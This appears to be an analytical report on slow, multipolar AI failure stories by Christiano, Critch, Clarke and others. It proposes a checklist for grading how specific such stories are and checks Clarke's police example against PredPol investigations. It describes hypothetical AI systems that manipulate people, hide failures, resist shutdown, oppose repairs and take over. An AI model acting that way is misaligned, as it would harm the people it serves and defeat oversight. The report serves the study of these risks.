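# Naming the deployers and decisions in multipolar stories of slow AI failure

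## What slow AI failure stories claim and whom they leave unnamed

A multipolar failure is a catastrophe that many artificial intelligence (AI) systems and organisations produce by interacting, with none of them in sole control. In most of the several accounts written by researchers who study long-term AI risk, people hand one kind of decision after another to machines. Each handover looks sensible to whoever makes it, but at some point humans can no longer take the decisions back. LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this writing, collects scenarios of AI catastrophe under the label *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, with the stated purpose of making abstract risks more tangible. The slow scenarios describe the mechanism much more concretely than the people involved. In them, "companies" automate and "governments" fall behind, and readers mostly have to guess which companies these are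 and what exactly they stopped deciding for themselves.

### The terms

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) wrote that AI catastrophe probably won't match the older, stereotyped image, in which a single system becomes far more capable than everything around it, takes its makers by surprise and seizes control. Slow failure is more like a traffic jam than a crash caused by a drunk driver, because every driver adds a car to the jam but nobody in particular causes it.

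How quickly a failure happens is separate from how many actors are involved. Christiano's essay describes both speeds. In one part, human influence gradually declines, and in the other, automated systems fail in a rapid cascade during a war or some other crisis. A multipolar failure can also be sudden. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described a "flash war" in which two countries set their warning systems to retaliate automatically and one of the systems malfunctions. Blame is hardest to place when many actors are involved and the change is slow, because the failure can't be traced to a single machine or day.

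The *deployer* is the organisation that puts an AI system to work and could in principle withdraw it. A supermarket that installs self-service tills is their deployer, and the manufacturer is not, because only the supermarket can bring the cashiers back. The *decision domain* is the class of decisions the deployer hands over, such as setting rents, approving medical claims or, on a much smaller scale, choosing the temperature of a home.

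A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Exam marks, for example, stand in for learning, and a school can raise the marks by drilling pupils on last year's paper. Christiano's examples include using reported crime to measure safety and wealth on paper to measure effective control over resources.

An AI system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its operator wants. A taxi driver who misreads the map while trying to reach the station still has it, unlike one who takes a longer route to raise the fare. The word "alignment" alone often has a broader meaning. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use it for economies and states as well as machines, to mean how well a system satisfies what humans want.

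*Lock-in* is the point after which a bad state of affairs can no longer be reversed. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Sam Clarke asked what would happen if research showed that using electricity would make the long-run future worse. He expected some studies of how to modify the grid and others attacking the original research, but thought it unlikely that anyone would switch the power off. Christiano described the same point for AI on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have delegated their work to something like a hundred billion artificial employees, those employees are collectively far more powerful than the humans who set them up, and almost everyone doing anything in the world opposes reversing the change.

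### Three families of story

The proxy-optimization story is the first part of Christiano's essay. Its premise is that trial and error works well on goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice, and poorly on goals such as helping Bob work out whether he should. Machine learning widens that gap. Law enforcement, legislatures and corporations therefore pursue proxies, the proxies diverge from what people cared about, and repairing them becomes too complicated for human reasoning. People really do get richer for a while, but they lose any real ability to influence where society is going.

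Critch's Production Web, published two years later, begins with office software. Competing technology firms sell a management assistant so good that managers can automate nearly all of their work, and companies that hold back fall behind. The mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading with one another, until their network needs nothing from anyone outside it. Their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. In an ending harsher than Christiano's, industry uses up farmland, drinking water and other things that humans need but machines do not, and humanity dies out.

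Gradual disempowerment, the newest of the families, is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people who take part in them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any coordinated power-seeking by machines. They say institutions have served people tolerably well largely because they could not run without them. In the US, labour earns around 60% of GDP and consumers spend around 70% of it. If human work is no longer needed, institutions have less reason to look after people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. The loss of influence in one system also spreads to others, since companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the gains on changing policy and public opinion.

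The families disagree about how much intent alignment would help. Christiano presents his story as what happens if nobody solves it. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, and Critch doubts that aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies would be enough. This disagreement matters for naming because a story in which the AI systems go wrong can explain the catastrophe by their behavior alone. If every system does roughly what its operator asked and a catastrophe still follows, the explanation has to include the operators' reasons, but the story identifies the operators only as "companies" and "decision-makers".

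### What a name changes

Hardly anyone would dispute the sentence "companies automate their decisions", but it is unclear how to check it. A more specific version might be "Firms that manage rental flats let a pricing program set each month's rents, and they judge the program by revenue per flat." This version includes a deployer, a decision domain and a proxy. A reader could call a property manager and ask whether it is true, whether anyone in the office still overrules the program, and what happens to an employee who does so often.

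Clarke made a similar change to the proxy-optimization story. Christiano had written about law enforcement in general, while Clarke wrote about US police departments with limited budgets and crime-rate targets that keep using cheap predictive algorithms biased against people of colour. In his version, even a chief who sees the harm clearly keeps the algorithm, because dropping it would probably raise the department's reported crime and damage the chief's career.

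The case for rewriting these stories to include actors is that without them, the stories are hard to test, hard to act on and hard to tell from ordinary institutional failure. This combines complaints that different critics have made separately and about different targets. Clarke complained that the 2019 story is "quite thin on some important details", meaning how likely lock-in is and how bad the locked-in world would be. He brought up the police departments while trying to work out how likely lock-in is.

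The sharpest criticism that such stories can't be tested applies to predictions of AI catastrophe in general. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that people who make these predictions offer no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites them. They have a stake in the matter, as they published the essay on the website of Mechanize, and they report that critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world. But slow stories are especially open to the charge of being untestable. Christiano warns that there may be no discrete point at which people agree that things have gone off the rails. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which rapid growth and apparent prosperity mask the loss of influence, so good economic news fits the story about as well as bad news does.

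Clarke's example of police departments gives a critic much more to examine than the general claim that "law enforcement will be optimised for the wrong thing". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on the post to ask whether we would really prefer higher crime, higher costs and merely human bias to lower crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm. Clarke granted that the algorithm might sometimes be the better choice, but said the risk of its becoming entrenched should also be counted. Neither of them settled the question, but naming police departments had made it one that evidence about policing could settle.

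Leaving deployers unnamed also makes it harder to act, because a regulator needs somebody to regulate and a campaigner needs somebody to write to. *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Part of the reason is surely that "reduce the pressure on decision-makers" gives no particular official anything to do. A critical response, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asks whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all if the AI is aligned, and whether society could deal with the problems as they emerge. Both are fair questions, but the answers depend on which decisions are handed over. A warehouse that lets software choose its delivery routes can reverse the choice in a week, but a court system that has stopped training judges can't recover that quickly.

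Slow AI failure stories also resemble failures that need no AI. Christiano concedes that, in the short term, the forces taking control from humans look much like corporate lobbying or principal-agent problems, in which someone hired to act for another person serves his own interests instead. The economist Robin Hanson took up that side of the story in a reply titled *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. A proxy can also diverge from its goal without machine learning. Clarke describes CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and that feeds into officers' pay and promotion. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80%, while officers told interviewers that the true fall was about 40%.

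What AI would add to such a case depends on what it replaces, and Clarke and Shah had different replacements in mind. Clarke had argued that people who tamper with a measure tend to get caught, as happened with CompStat, and that machine-learning systems might escape detection because they are hard to interpret. Shah replied that such systems are easier to inspect than people, so replacing officials one at a time need not make things worse, though replacing a whole institution with a single system might. Clarke said he had been imagining whole institutions being replaced, and agreed that the original story felt closer to the replacement of individuals. The 2019 text allows both readings, but the chance of anyone noticing the failure differs a good deal between them.

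Writers have since filled such gaps in two ways, both of which this report calls "rewrites." Some explicitly revised an earlier story, as Clarke did with Christiano's and Critch did with his own. Others wrote later accounts that added actors to the same mechanism, but did not present those accounts as revisions.

### The view that names do not matter

Critch would say that looking for names is the wrong way to explain the failure. He calls what drives the Production Web a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if one walker is distracted and has to catch up, or if different people take the lead along the way. In his account, competitive pressure to produce works the same way, so who automates first makes little difference to the outcome. Kulveit and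 colleagues rely on a similar idea when they write that those who resist the pressure will eventually lose their place to those who do not. If they are right, naming a firm can mislead by drawing attention to it when removing it would change nothing.

This is a serious objection, but it is stronger against proper names than against specificity. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the concept, explained in a comment posted as tkgilbert that "agent-agnostic" refers to settings where roles and the structure of a market explain more than the conduct of particular firms. He would look at, among other things, whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in and whether unions exist. These questions can be answered for rental housing or health insurance, but not for "companies" in general. Named cases could also test the claim that the pressure works through anyone, since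 it predicts much the same drift in an insurer as in a police department. Critch himself leaves such details open. He writes that to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, somebody must first work out what level is tolerable "in any given domain of production", and what the people with a stake in that domain would need to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative than the old one.

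## How to check how specific a failure story is

A reader can find out what a slow failure story leaves unspecified by asking the same questions of every story and grading the answers. The checklist used here has eight questions and was written for this report. Nobody has tested it on a panel of readers, so two careful readers may well differ by a point on some answers. It measures only specificity, so a story can score well and still be false, and each added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

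### The questions and the scale

1. Who deploys the system?
2. Which decision does the deployer hand over?
3. By what measure does the deployer judge the system?
4. Why does the deployer hand the decision over?
5. Who should have checked the system, and why does the check fail?
6. Who suffers, and how?
7. What makes the result irreversible?
8. What observation would count against the story?

Each answer gets a score from 0 to 3. The table applies the scale to the earlier example of landlords and pricing software.

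| Score | What the story gives | Who deploys the system? | Why hand the decision over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | "Rents are set by AI" | No reason |
| 1 | A general role | "Companies" | "Competition" |
| 2 | A sector, or an invented organisation with a defined job | "Firms that manage rental flats" | "Managers who set rents by hand earn less per flat than rivals who use the program" |
| 3 | A real organisation or documented case | A landlord with a name and address | That landlord's own record of why it bought the program |

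The same steps work for answers that are not about an organisation. On the eighth question, "people stay in charge" would score 1, because it is hard to say what anyone would look at to check it. "Rents rise no faster where landlords use the program than where they don't" would score 2, and a published comparison of rents that a sceptic could look up would score 3.

The scorer should quote the story before scoring it, because people who find a story convincing tend to fill in details it leaves out. Many stories have several strands, such as one about the police and another about investors. Such a story gets the score that fits most of its strands.

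Adding up the eight scores hides most of what the exercise finds, because stories with very different gaps can get the same total. Suppose one story scores 3, 3 and 2 on the first three questions and 0 on the rest. It reports that a real company lets software make a certain decision and judges it by a certain kind of number, but it gives no reason to think that harm will follow. Another story scores 2 on the third question, 0 on the last and 1 on the other six. It runs all the way from handover to lock-in but doesn't identify anyone in particular who acts. Both total 8 out of 24. The steps between scores also differ in size. Going from "companies" to "insurers" takes one word, but going from "insurers" to a documented case may take months of research.

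Vivid writing, dates and large numbers can make a story feel specific even when it answers none of the questions. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai listed scenarios he thought Christiano had left out. The first was that "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane". The line is hard to forget, but it leaves out who is waging the war. It would be unfair to grade it as a finished story, since Dai meant it as one item in a list. He also warned that a vivid story about one AI risk could stick in readers' minds until they took it for the main or only one.

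In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around the sun) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He gives exact years but doesn't say what any organisation does in them. A date helps only when it is part of an answer, as in "by 2030 most large landlords will use the program". The same is true of numbers. Part I of the essay mentions "millions of optimizers" without identifying any of them.

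A dull story can be much more specific. Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined a learning system that controls all the traffic lights in a city and is rewarded for reducing jams. It sends drivers round in circles, because a moving car does not count as part of a jam. Nobody dies and the story gives no year, but the reader knows which decision the city has handed over and what the system is rewarded for reducing.

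### Part I of *What failure looks like*

Christiano's proxy-optimization story is a fair test because researchers have taken it seriously. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) draws on a survey aimed at leading researchers in AI safety and governance. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and to say how it happened. On average, respondents gave Christiano's story a probability of 18%.

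The story has four main strands, each only a sentence or two long. Corporations deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, but eventually they make that profit mostly through manipulation, theft, extortion and the capture of regulators. Investors own shares in these corporations and try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Law enforcement reduces complaints and makes people report feeling safer, in time by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Legislation seems to address real problems, but eventually it seems to only because people can no longer perceive those problems.

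| Question | Answer in part I | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Corporations, investors, law enforcement, lawmakers | 1 |
| Decision | Running companies, investing, policing, making law | 1 |
| Measure | Profit, complaints, reported crime, wealth on paper | 2 |
| Reason for handing over | Measurable goals are easier to pursue, and states that hold back fall behind | 1 |
| Check | "We" repair the proxies until the job becomes too complex | 1 |
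| Harm | Manipulation and coercion, then loss of influence over the future | 1 |
| Irreversibility | Millions of optimisers oppose any large repair | 1 |
| Evidence against | None given | 0 |

**Deployer.** Law enforcement is a sector and would earn a 2 by itself. "Corporations" and "investors" are about as general as roles can be. Legislation is not an organisation, so the deployer there could be a parliament, a party or a lobbying firm that drafts bills. *What failure looks like* uses only "we" for the people who construct the proxies.

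**Decision.** The four strands include goals but not the decisions the software makes. A police force that wants fewer complaints might let software choose where to send patrols, which complaints to investigate or which figures to publish. If the software assigns patrols, the likely problem is too many officers on some streets and too few on others. Letting it choose which complaints to investigate would lead much more directly to suppressed complaints, the failure Christiano describes. To prevent that failure, a reader would need to know which decision the force had handed to the software.

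**Measure.** This is the story's best answer. Christiano pairs several measures with the things they stand in for, such as reported life satisfaction with actually living a good life. Companies do calculate profit, and police forces do count complaints. Only the strand about legislation lacks a number that someone could look up. The answer scores only 2 because the story doesn't describe a particular organisation pursuing one of these numbers and getting the wrong result.

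**Reason for handing over.** Christiano points to the advantage that machine learning gives to measurable goals, and to institutions that already favour such goals. He adds that any state that really slows down will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. That explains why a state might carry on, but not why a police force would. A police force has no competitor that will take over the city if it solves fewer burglaries, so it must have some other reason, such as its budget or a mayor's promise, and the story doesn't give one.

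**Check.** The score is low because it depends on whether a story identifies the checker, and here the checkers are "we" and some regulators who appear only when corporations capture them. That is a little harsh, because the account of how checking could fail is good and carefully argued. Once repairing the proxies is beyond human reasoning, the repairers have to work by trial and error, so they also end up pursuing something easy to measure, perhaps over a longer period.

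**Harm.** Consumers, citizens and investors are all manipulated, and humanity ends up with little say over its future. It is unclear how bad this would be to live through, and readers have reached very different conclusions. Ben Pace, who wrote a digest of *What failure looks like* and its comments, described a world in which Congress's approval ratings rise while people's lives are miserable, although in Christiano's own version they get richer for a while. Pace warned that he had probably made the most errors where he tried to emphasise concrete details more than the original did. Another reader imagined people leading great lives without much control over the future, but mentioned this to about six others interested in AI safety and found that none of them shared the impression. Clarke and Martin guessed that the chance that the machines would leave some humans alone was perhaps 50:50.

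**Irreversibility.** Saying that a collective of optimisers opposes repairs explains only in general terms why the failure can't be reversed. Years later, a commenter posting as Mau quoted Christiano's clarification that power-seeking by misaligned AI was the main way the problem would get locked in. Power-seeking is largely covered in the second part of the essay, so the first part doesn't really explain why the failure it describes would be locked in.

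**Evidence against.** Looking prosperous is one of the machines' goals in the story, so prosperity cannot count against it. The story depends on machine-learning systems being worse at goals that are hard to measure, so a sympathetic reader could test it by checking whether they are. But Christiano does not propose this test in the essay, so the score is 0 under the rule about using the story's own words. Barnett and colleagues complain of the same lack of a test in predictions of AI doom generally.

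### The gaps behind the early objections

Few of the essay's first readers objected to the vagueness itself. Rohin Shah agreed with other commenters that the essay was "light on concrete details" but found even the abstract stories much more compelling than the usual descriptions of the future. Richard Ngo returned to the essay for examples to quote, found them "all very vague" and lowered his credence in the scenario, though the passage he had in mind was in part II. Most critics of part I raised other objections, which Christiano could not have answered without details that the story lacks.

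Several critics doubted that the checks would fail. In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, the forum user Grue_Slinky argued this with a historical example. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his meals and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate normally. Grue_Slinky concluded that people try a new method on everything, soon notice where it doesn't work and stop using it there.

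Dantzig, however, deployed the program, checked its output and would have suffered from its mistakes himself, so he was going to find out about the vinegar. The story about law enforcement is worrying because the people who buy the system might be different from those who suffer under it. Part I doesn't say who either group is, so the story could still end as well as Dantzig's did. One commenter replied to Grue_Slinky that early algorithms only made recommendations, which people could ignore, while newer systems act with some autonomy and make subtler mistakes. That distinction is reasonable, but whether it applies depends on the decision. Software that recommends a patrol route is still like Dantzig's program if a sergeant reads the recommendation and throws it away.

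Hobson, who invented the traffic lights, was optimistic for similar reasons. He argued that a system learning by trial and error would have to cause several public outcries before it found a kind of harm that nobody noticed. His example was a crime-reduction system that makes the forms for reporting a crime longer. Reported crime falls, and people quickly see why. He didn't expect such systems to be much more powerful, or less aligned, than modern capitalism. Shah also somewhat expected the problem in part I to be solved by default, because people could use better AI to improve their own reasoning. Both arguments rely on somebody having the access and motive to look, so neither can be settled for "law enforcement" in general. A police force's own statistics office, for example, has excellent access but may have very little motive.

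The absence of any test also led two readers to disagree about whether the story in Part I was already coming true, since nothing in it would show either of them to be wrong. As the 2010s ended, Grue_Slinky saw no particular evidence that it was, although machine learning was already in wide use, and asked when the effects should become noticeable. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the original essay, asked whether it was about a future catastrophe at all or just described current events. He thought existing systems had already made the problem much worse.

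The best attempt to supply evidence came in a reply beneath Grue_Slinky's post, where a commenter quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Russell argued that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing its users, because people with extreme views are more predictable. This example has a deployer, a decision and a measure. The quotation also includes a bracketed note that, according to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, Facebook had changed this some time earlier. The note doesn't settle whether Russell was right about the effect on users, but because the example involved a real company, someone could dispute what its software did.

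Tobias Baumann asked why powerful AI would make things worse when human organisations already optimise for whatever is easy to measure. He thought current machine learning has difficulty with other goals, but advanced AI might not. Christiano replied that machine learning largely means trying many things and doing more of what works. He agreed that advanced AI need not always be best at measurable goals, and said he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. He explained the technique but not the change Baumann had asked about. A reader can see a change only by comparing how an organisation used to make a decision with how it makes the same decision now, and part I doesn't specify a decision.

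Grue_Slinky's third objection was that machine learning has many weaknesses, so it is odd to build a catastrophe on its tendency to reach a target by the wrong route. Machine learning also needs huge amounts of data, for example, and economists have at most a few hundred yearly figures for a country's GDP. The missing detail is the deployer's reason for handing the decision to a model and leaving it there. The owner of a model with too little data can usually see that it performs badly and stops using it, but a model that reaches its target by the wrong route looks like a success, so the deployer has a reason to keep it. This is probably the best reply to Grue_Slinky, but it only works if someone in the story reads the model's results and is rewarded for them.

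Robin Hanson disputed how large the harm would be. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he argued that what people lose when others act for them generally grows in proportion to the activity. Someone who does twice as much through agents gets about twice the value and loses about twice as much to the agents' failings. On that view, more capable AI should leave people better off, even though they lose a larger amount to their agents. Beneath Grue_Slinky's post, a commenter quoted Christiano as saying that AI would probably still increase people's absolute wealth, and that the problem was their shrinking share of influence over the future. So Hanson and Christiano may not disagree much about money. They judge who suffers by different measures, Hanson by wealth and Christiano by influence, and the essay is not explicit about which one it uses.

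Carl Shulman pressed Christiano on what happens afterwards. He thought the wording led people to imagine a catastrophe in which robot armies never take control, and he quoted a Vox article by Dylan Matthews that had described the first scenario as human irrelevance rather than extinction. Christiano answered that robot armies were not a short-term concern in part I. He thought developers could probably train systems to avoid obvious killing, for example by having people rate videos of the predicted results, and that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. But he agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year. This ending is much more violent than the one he had published, and he said part I was misleading in that sense.

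Shulman also doubted that people could stay in partial control for long. He argued that people who still had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like click-maximising on Facebook, while people who had lost the power to undo such things would go on to lose nearly everything. To defend a slow decline between these extremes, Christiano would need to explain what stops people from reversing the change while they still have some control. Clarke tried to explain this the following year.

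### Two other ways of laying out a scenario

Other researchers have built grids for comparing AI catastrophes, mostly to expose technical and social assumptions. Clarke and Martin sorted seven scenarios by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems' goals go wrong. *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?* lists four further assumptions they then examined: the crucial human decisions, the competitive pressures, the capabilities AI needs to take over, and the "hackability" of alignment, meaning how far people can correct bad behaviour with small fixes as problems appear.

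In their table, part I of Christiano's essay depends on three crucial decisions: people develop AI powerful enough to transform the economy, automate on a large scale, and respond inadequately to warning signs. Competitive pressures give people incentives to keep deploying AI and some reason to fix small errors. Takeover capabilities are irrelevant because control passes to the machines without a takeover. Hackability is moderate. If it were lower, the systems would go violently wrong, and if it were very high, people would not lose control.

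This layout is particularly useful for checking the reason for handing over. Clarke and Martin point out that in a fast story, AI improves too suddenly for anyone to respond, while a slow story has to explain why many actors keep deploying a dangerous technology for years. They suggest profit, military advantage, real uncertainty about whether anything is wrong, and beneficiaries with the money and motive to weaken regulation. Only some of these explanations may apply to a police force or a property manager.

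The table doesn't name who makes each decision, though, which undermines one of its uses. Clarke and Martin argue that a scenario is less plausible if many crucial decisions must all go wrong. "Choose to automate systems on a large scale" is one cell in the table, but it would involve thousands of choices by insurers, landlords, ministries and banks. Counting it as one decision suggests that a single sensible person might have prevented the catastrophe, while counting each choice separately makes the scenario look extremely improbable, unless some common pressure pushes all the deciders the same way. To know which count is right, we need to know who decides and how much they influence one another. The same three decisions also appear in the row for the Production Web, with small disasters added to the warning signs, so they barely distinguish Christiano's story from Critch's.

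Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, started from a complaint very close to the one behind the checklist, that warnings of AI catastrophe rarely include concrete steps from present systems to disaster. The paper describes six kinds of risk along seven dimensions and traces each from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. In Chin's scenario, capable AI comes into widespread use, and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive.

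The entry for gradual loss of control lists "variable" for the two of the seven dimensions that seem to address responsibility, "entity" and "competency". Chin uses that label for a dimension that isn't specifically relevant to a risk. "Entity" records whether a risk comes from humans, AI or both, so even a definite answer there would not identify a deployer. "Competency" separates systems that succeed at something people don't want from systems that fail at something people do want. The paper's summary table contradicts the entry by listing gradual loss of control as "competent". Which of these two kinds of failure it is affects who should do the checking. Christiano's law-enforcement system is very competent at reducing complaints, so it would pass a test of whether it works, while a system that made bad arrests would fail.

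Chin has less trouble with biological weapons, where the entity is human and the path includes a malicious actor who designs, produces and releases the agent. In the slow case, Chin concludes that little can be done at the developer's end, because people want capable AI, and that most of the work lies in managing how AI enters society and in meeting people's needs. But between the developer and the person without a job is an employer who decided to replace the staff. The path describes that decision only as "widespread use", so it includes no measure aimed at the employer.

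Chin's historical comparison is much more specific than the scenario it illustrates. On 6 May 2010 the leading US stock indices fell, erasing almost $1 trillion of market value, and recovered within half an hour. Investigators at the Securities and Exchange Commission traced the fall to one very large order to sell futures contracts, followed by selling from high-frequency trading algorithms. Here the decision is to place trades, the deployers are trading firms that a regulator can find, and the check is an official investigation. Chin uses the crash to show that a change that takes years, as the move to automated trading did, can end in a collapse that takes minutes. As a precedent for gradual loss of control, it is weakest on the seventh question, because the market recovered so quickly.

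## Adding institutions to the proxy-optimization story

Part I of *What failure looks like* left open why people who can still see that something is wrong don't reverse course. Clarke spent about 70 hours on that question, mostly during a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and published what he called his best guess in September 2020. He kept Christiano's premises that intent alignment is unsolved and that AI does a very large share of the economy's work, though he says in a footnote that he fears the same outcome even if intent alignment is solved. He described five mechanisms that could produce lock-in. Short-term incentives, regulatory capture and honest disagreement delay any repair, and then dependence on the machines and opposition from them make the delay permanent.

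### Five reasons nobody turns back

An organisation that gives up a useful but harmful system falls behind on its own targets and loses influence to organisations that keep theirs. So each keeps its system, even when all of them would be better off without these systems. Clarke illustrates these short-term incentives with the police department that keeps its biased software because hiring staff to think through the biases would cost money and not lower the crime rate.

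Regulatory capture means that people who profit from the systems lobby against anyone who tries to restrain them. Clarke's example is Facebook, which knew that its handling of user data and the spread of misinformation had caused trouble in the 2016 presidential election but still spent, by his figure, $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. He also says that BP, Shell, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Total have spent €251 million since 2010 trying to weaken the EU's climate laws. These are the most precisely identified organisations in his post, but heavy spending on lobbying doesn't prove that a regulator gave in. To show capture, Clarke would have to name a rule that Facebook opposed and the official who dropped it.

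People can honestly disagree because they may really be better off for a while. The system's defenders will also have favorable figures, since the machines optimize whatever the figures measure, while critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better. Clarke illustrates this with the argument over whether capitalism is good or bad in the long run, but in that example nobody deploys anything or hands over a decision. He comes closer to a usable case when he briefly mentions that people might disagree over whether AI systems that replaced judges were serving society's goals.

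His thought experiment about giving up electricity is an example of dependency, and he adds a more specific mechanism, loss of skill. If AI systems do most of the work of doctors, lawyers and businesspeople, society would probably save money by closing most of the schools that train humans for those jobs, and then hardly anyone would be able to take the work back.

AI systems could also oppose a repair. They could do this quietly by keeping every indicator improving, so that nobody sees a reason to intervene, and eventually by changing what people want or notice. Clarke's example is Stuart Russell's disputed claim about social media algorithms. A system might also openly resist being shut down, because it would then score worse. How far it would go depends on how general it is. Clarke imagines an AI police service whose only goal is to have few complaints by the end of the day. It wouldn't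 run advertisements telling the public that complaining is useless, because they would take effect too late, but it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents or cut funding for research on better replacements.

Clarke then looked for these mechanisms in history. Incentives, lobbying and doubt all delayed action on climate change, although physics makes that damage permanent without any machine having to defend it. Farming communities outnumbered and displaced foragers, even though farming arguably made people's lives worse. After a few generations, the farmers couldn't have fed themselves by hunting and gathering, and had probably lost many of the skills.

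His closest match is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had a substantial say in the country's future. Tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, so each tribe gained by selling land for guns and metal tools, but the Māori as a whole lost land to which more settlers would come. In 1848, by Clarke's figures, the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Most early contact was peaceful, trade made the Māori richer at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. Once established, the British broke agreements about land use, confiscated more land and went to war.

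Rohin Shah thought the example fitted surprisingly well, and it is the most complete story in the post. It includes a decision-maker (a chief), a decision (selling land), a reason and an irreversible result. But the British arrived with purposes of their own and an empire behind them, while predictive policing software has neither. It would have to acquire something like them before the comparison held, and a sceptic doubts that it would.

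Shah also said that dependency and opposition were the main reasons he expected lock-in. Nearly all the real organisations Clarke names illustrate incentives and lobbying instead. For dependency, he offers a thought experiment about electricity and a forecast about medical schools, and for opposition, Russell's claim and the example of New Zealand. If Shah is right, Clarke added the most detail to the less important mechanisms.

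### Checking the police example

Clarke wrote that US police departments use biased predictive algorithms, but did not say what the algorithms predict or what officers do with the predictions. One example is PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will happen and suggests where police should patrol. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation by The Markup, a US news outlet, and Gizmodo, analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions that reporters had found on an unsecured server. Between 2018 and 2021, the software may have influenced police patrols around more than one in 33 US residents. Neighbourhoods where it suggested few patrols tended to be whiter and richer, and many of them went years without any predictions. In most of the 38 jurisdictions that The Markup compared, Black and Latino residents were over-represented in the most heavily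 targeted areas.

That supports Clarke's claim that the patrols are distributed unequally. Whether the inequality is a bias in the software depends partly on where crimes happen, which reported crime doesn't fully show.

Clarke's next claim holds up less well. He said nobody can remove the bias, because nobody knows how to design an algorithm that pursues something as hard to measure as fairness. The Markup (2021) described a 2018 study, led by one of PredPol's founders, of what the software would have done in Indianapolis. Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrolling as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The researchers found an adjustment to the algorithm that narrowed the gap but made its predictions less accurate. So two years before Clarke's post, researchers knew how to make such software fairer, at least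 in the sense of spreading patrols more evenly.

This correction supports Clarke's point about short-term incentives, because a police chief who is judged on the crime rate has an obvious reason to refuse a fairer but less accurate program. But it weakens the part of Clarke's argument that relies on the proxy-optimization story, because that story depends on machines being bad at goals nobody can measure, and patrols are easy to count.

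Shah doubted that the police are an example of bad short-term incentives, asking whether a biased algorithm might be better than human bias and more crime, though he called this something of a nitpick. The police are an example only if someone with complete power and a long view would choose differently from the police chief. Testing this means comparing a department that uses the software with one that relies on people, which can't be done for "law enforcement" in general.

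PredPol's founders, the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham and the computer scientist George Mohler, had already made a comparison of this kind with data from Los Angeles. They said that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the crime hot spots. A month before Clarke's post, The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) reported that they cited this research in answer to charges of bias. The founders have a stake in the answer, and equal arrest rates don't rule out unequal patrols. But if they are right, replacing the analysts made little difference to bias as measured by arrests, and the choice in Los Angeles depended mostly on crime and cost.

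Clarke and Shah both assumed that the software helps reduce crime. The Markup's *Prediction*, a series of investigations, includes a test of the same company's software, by then renamed Geolitica, in Plainfield, New Jersey. Its predictions there were right less than 1% of the time. The patrols may still have helped, since a police car might prevent the crime that the software predicted. But if the software did little to reduce crime in Plainfield, dropping it wouldn't have raised reported crime or damaged anyone's career. Clarke's explanation would then fail for that department, which would have had some other reason for buying the software, such as a persuasive sales pitch.

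### One employee or a whole institution

Shah expected AI to replace people one at a time during the period when we can still prevent the failure, rather than replacing whole institutions as Clarke had imagined. He thought that by the time AI replaces institutions, we are probably far past the point where we could do anything.

A commenter, Ofer, doubted that replacing individuals was safe either. If a newspaper puts a strange article on its front page, a reader can ask the editor why, or ask other editors for their opinion. Finding out why Facebook's algorithm showed a certain post to a certain person is much harder. Ofer also worried about how systems in different institutions might affect one another, such as an AI that advises a chief executive and one that advises the regulator. Shah thought hidden dealings between such systems unlikely, because developers would probably train them to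 communicate in ordinary language and behave in vaguely human ways. Ofer replied that they would have to compete with systems trained purely on business measures, such as profit or the time users spend on a site.

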